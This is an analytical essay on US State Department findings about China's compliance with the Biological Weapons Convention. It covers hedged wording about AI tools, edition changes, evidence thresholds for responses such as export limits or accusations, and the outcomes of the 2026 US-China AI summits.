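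The newspaper reported that the state is using AI tools for weapons work, but the assessment said only that it probably could. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a state can use AI tools for weapons work, and a 10% chance that it does so if it can. The chance that it is using them is then only 7%. These figures are invented, but the chance that a state is using the tools can never be higher than the chance that it is able to use them.

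The department also wrote that China "probably is unable to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation". The Washington Times reported as fact that China's military cannot build advanced equipment for biological research. This change made China look weaker, so the reporter may simply have had a habit of dropping qualifiers.

The department's drafting made the mistake easier to make. Officials put the sentence about AI under the heading "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", although an ability is not conduct. Their introduction defines "violation" and "compliance concern" but not "probably", so readers can't be sure that it means 55–80%. That would be a surprisingly low probability for a country with China's scientists, since the tools are free. Officials could have prevented most of the confusion by adding a sentence on whether they had evidence of actual use.

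### How the finding on China changed

The table compares the entries on China in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the report.

| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Activities of concern | China "continued to engage" in them | China "previously engaged" in them |
| Toxins | "Possible development" for military purposes | "Research" for potential military purposes |
| Who studies marine toxins | The PLA's research organisations | China's research organisations |
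| Description of those toxins | "Dual-use" | No such label |
| Sites of the old programme | Not named | Beijing and Lingbao |
| AI | Not mentioned | "Probably is capable of using" public tools |
| Talks with China | A meeting in Washington in November 2023 | None recorded for 2024 |

In the changed wording, "previously" and "research" make the finding milder, but dropping "dual-use" makes the same toxins sound more sinister. Replacing the PLA with China as a whole also weakens the complaint that the research is missing from China's declarations. States are supposed to declare their biological defence research, which might not include a civilian university's work on shellfish poisoning.

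The Washington Times reported that intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on shellfish poisoning as cover for weapons work. The department's entry doesn't mention food safety or any other innocent explanation, so readers can't compare the alternatives.

The change of administration may explain the past tense. The 2025 edition came out under President Trump, and its introduction notes that it covers activities under the previous administration. But officials kept the present tense for Russia and Iran in the same edition, so the change can't be the whole explanation. Weaker evidence, diplomacy or careless editing could each account for the difference.

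Readers who treat changes in wording as evidence should do so consistently. In 2021 The Washington Times interpreted a "slight but significant" change as a sign that American agencies had resolved some questions about China's covert work. By the same reasoning, the milder wording of 2025 might suggest new doubts, but that year the newspaper reported that the finding "further confirms" earlier charges. The safest inference is that the department still had a compliance concern in 2025 and had not found a violation by China.

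The historical part of the finding contains an error that affects the legal analysis. Officials wrote that China produced biological weapons at the two sites before "signing the BWC in 1972", but the same entry correctly says that China joined in 1984. According to The Washington Times (2022), an earlier edition said China's offensive work lasted until 1987. By those dates, only about the last three years of the programme could have broken the treaty, though China would still have had to destroy any weapons it held when it joined.

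### Secret sources and public evidence

*The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, criticised the 2020 edition. In one example, on nuclear testing, officials wrote that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy, then that they did not know how many, "if any", it had carried out in 2019, and they left the details to a classified annex. FAS also accused the administration of using the report to justify leaving treaties. The group was defending arms control agreements that the administration wanted to abandon, but anyone can check its complaint about missing evidence, which applies equally to the biological findings of 2025.

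The department replies in the report's introduction that the report gives as much information as possible at the unclassified level. Secrecy is often necessary because publishing an intercepted message can reveal how an agency obtained it, and describing a meeting can identify the person who reported it.

That defence doesn't cover evidence already public. Officials cite "open source reports" for Iran's work on bioregulators but don't name any. If their evidence on Chinese marine toxins includes journal articles, they could list the titles without exposing anyone. They could also describe the kind of source behind a judgement, since readers would treat satellite images differently from a defector's account. The declassification plan that Congress ordered in the 2026 intelligence law would be a good place to require this.

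### What each error costs

If analysts miss a weapons programme, their government may not develop the right vaccines, buy suitable detectors or train its doctors. The coalition that went to war with Iraq in 1991 had based its plans on a serious underestimate of Iraq's biological weapons, though Iraq did not use them.

A false alarm can lead to sanctions on legitimate laboratories or help to justify a war, as happened with Iraq in 2003. It can also end scientific cooperation, which harms medicine and makes monitoring harder. Foreign co-authors visit laboratories, know the staff and notice when a colleague stops talking about a project. If they leave, analysts may mistake the loss of contact for new evidence of secrecy.

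At worst, an accusation could push a government towards the weapons it is accused of having. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative made a related argument in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington. He argued that a state's intent depends on its wider goals, such as security or prestige. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals, tend to assume the worst and let suspicion spread from one area of rivalry to another.

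Paxton applies this to AI. Prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing the gains from AI, and some also say AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders could see their exclusion as a threat and become more suspicious that the United States wants biological weapons. Each country's defensive work would then look more menacing to the other, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

The Soviet case supports part of this argument. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek of Biopreparat later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the renunciation. Their disbelief made their work easier to justify, but this does not show that the Soviet programme would have been smaller if they had believed it.

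The weak step in the argument is the move from fear of American AI to a biological weapons programme. Paxton himself notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. A government worried about falling behind in AI has more obvious responses, such as building more data centres or strengthening its nuclear forces. A statement by a Chinese official or military author linking American AI to a need for biological weapons would directly support this step. RAND's review of PLA writings found little discussion of AI and weapons of mass destruction, though the journals it covered did not include biology.

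No one has shown that Cuba started a programme after the American accusation of 2002. On this evidence, accusations probably do more to reduce openness than to prompt weapons programmes. Losing openness is still a substantial harm, because analysts rely on it.

### The case for speaking publicly

Withholding a warning also has drawbacks. A public warning gives hospitals and allies time to prepare and gives other governments a basis for joining sanctions. A government that expects exposure may decide that a secret programme isn't worth the risk. Those who favour deterrence also doubt that negotiation is a realistic alternative. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

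The Soviet case is a problem for this view because the programme continued through a decade of American accusations. Accusations alone give a government little reason to confess, and Iraq's admissions of 1995 suggest that pressure works better when inspectors have access to sites and records they can use to challenge false explanations.

A state can also deter an attack without accusing anyone, because good vaccines and early detection reduce what an attacker could achieve. But a government that builds more defensive laboratories should declare them fully to avoid the misperception that Paxton describes.

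### How much evidence each action needs

A government needs less evidence to order more satellite images than to accuse another state in public. It should act if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that a programme exists, *B* the harm that the action would prevent if it does, and *F* the harm that the action would cause if it doesn't. The condition is then *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*).

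| Action | Main harm if there is no programme | Invented ratio of *F* to *B* | Probability needed | Evidence to seek first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Wasted staff time | 1 to 19 | 5% | An unexplained inconsistency |
| Private query | Some offence, and a hint of what analysts know | 1 to 4 | 20% | A specific fact that the other government could explain |
| Export limits | Lost trade and research | 2 to 3 | 40% | A link between the buyer, the item and the suspected work |
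| Public accusation | Lasting hostility and lost credibility | 4 to 1 | 80% | Verified weapons-specific activity that officials can describe publicly |

In the toxin example, a probability of 33% would justify closer monitoring and a private query. A probability of 50% would also justify export limits, so the decision to impose them could depend on whether the newspaper had an independent witness. Neither figure would justify a public accusation.

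*B* counts only the harm that the action would prevent. If an accusation had a 1% chance of stopping a programme, its benefit would be roughly 1% of the harm from the programme, however large that harm was. If that benefit were nine times *F*, a 10% probability would be enough to justify the accusation. People who want early accusations because a biological attack might be so destructive would therefore also have to consider how likely an accusation is to prevent one.

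#### Private queries

The yearly American and Chinese talks on BWC compliance lapsed after 2019. Chinese officials did not join the next meeting, citing unspecified technical problems, according to The Washington Times. They refused again the following year. After the November 2023 meeting in Washington, the U.S. Department of State recorded no bilateral talks with China on the subject in 2024. In November 2024 it raised its concerns about Chinese toxin research at a meeting of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with other governments present.

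The department also recorded no discussions in 2024 with Russia or Iran about their compliance with the BWC. A government can refuse such talks to protect a weapons programme, legitimate military secrets or its pride, so a refusal alone is weak evidence.

#### Export limits

Governments can restrict exports without concluding that a weapons programme exists. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and related institutes, which do much of China's biological defence work. The stated reason, according to The Washington Times, was "brain-control weaponry", so an analyst would be wrong to cite the restrictions as an American finding about biological weapons.

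The department has also restricted several units of BGI, the genomics company. In 2020 it cited genetic analysis used in the repression of Uyghurs, and in 2023 it cited the risks of surveillance and of diversion to military programmes. These allegations are serious and have their own evidence, and none depends on showing that BGI works on biological weapons.

Export limits are more promising for equipment than for published AI models, which anyone can download. If the State Department is right that China depends on foreign innovation for complex scientific equipment, restrictions could slow a weapons programme. They would also slow vaccine research and give China another reason to make its own equipment. Foreign suppliers would then have fewer sales records for analysts to study.

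### What the 2026 summits produced

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Such a protocol could make it harder for terrorists to get help with biological weapons, but it would not restrict either government's own research.

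In September the leaders agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes both agreements but nothing on biological weapons, laboratories or the American proposal for an AI verification system. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

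The US and Chinese governments described their AI agreement differently. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's list, however, uses "AI" throughout. An analyst should therefore compare both governments' accounts before describing anything as agreed. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military competition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

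Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment concerns who makes military decisions, so a weapons laboratory run entirely by people would comply with it.

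Biology has come up in less formal settings. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks. The new incident channel could carry a warning that someone had used an AI model to try to make a pathogen, but Xinhua's list doesn't define an "AI incident". Questions about an undeclared toxin laboratory would fit better in arms control talks like those the two governments held in November 2023.
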